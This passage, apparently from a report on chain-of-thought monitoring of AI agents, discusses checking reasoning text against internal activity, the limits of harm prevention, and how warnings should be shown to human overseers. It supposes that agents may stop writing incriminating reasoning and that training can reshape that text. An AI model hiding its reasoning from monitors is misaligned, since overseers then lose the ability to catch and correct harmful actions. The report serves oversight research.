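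Researchers could compare the reasoning text with the model's internal activity while both are still useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, suggests checking whether the passages a monitor flags as important also stand out in the internal activity. This is a form of analytical redundancy, and a growing mismatch could be an early sign that the text is becoming less useful.

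The Institute interviewed 25 experts for its May 2026 report and concluded that these newer methods were not yet mature enough to make up for losing the reasoning text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, likewise judged in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that methods for reading a model's internal activity did not yet provide similar insight. The experts the Institute interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions could prevent harm if developers added safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious steps. Preventing harm this way looks more feasible for payments, which a bank can hold, than for emails, which nobody can take back.

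A company can also preserve the reasoning text for longer by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Guan and colleagues found that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power, so it costs the company more to run.

### Whether people should read it

Some of the evidence supports keeping reasoning text off human displays altogether. The text reads like an explanation even when it is incomplete, so it may reassure people too easily, as the agent's plausible steps did in Microsoft's studies. Showing it might also make it less informative. A company whose customers read the text has a reason to make it look tidy, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* notes that direct or indirect training pressure can reshape reasoning text.

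Someone who has 30 minutes to decide whether a warning is false needs to see what set it off. Taylor's report ranks reasoning text among the evidence most likely to convince decision-makers to act. Without it, the overseer has to trust the monitor, which is itself an AI model and may come from the same company as the agent.

The case for showing the reasoning text is stronger when it contains something incriminating. Suppose 1% of tasks go wrong, and the agent writes something incriminating in 60% of those and, by chance, in 1% of the good ones. By Bayes' rule, an incriminating passage raises the probability of a problem from 1% to 38%, while a clean text lowers it only to 0.4%. If models come to write incriminating passages in just 20% of bad tasks, a passage still raises the probability to 17%, but a clean text lowers it only to 0.8%.

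The console should show the passage that triggered a warning next to the action and the outside record of what happened. The full text can stay one click away for investigations. The console should not show a green tick when the text triggers no warning, and it should label missing text as missing, just as the silenced stall warning on flight 447 needed a label.

None of the studies above compares how people judge a monitor's warnings with and without the passage. A company could run that comparison on its own past warnings, if the test includes enough false alarms to identify reviewers who believe every alarming sentence.
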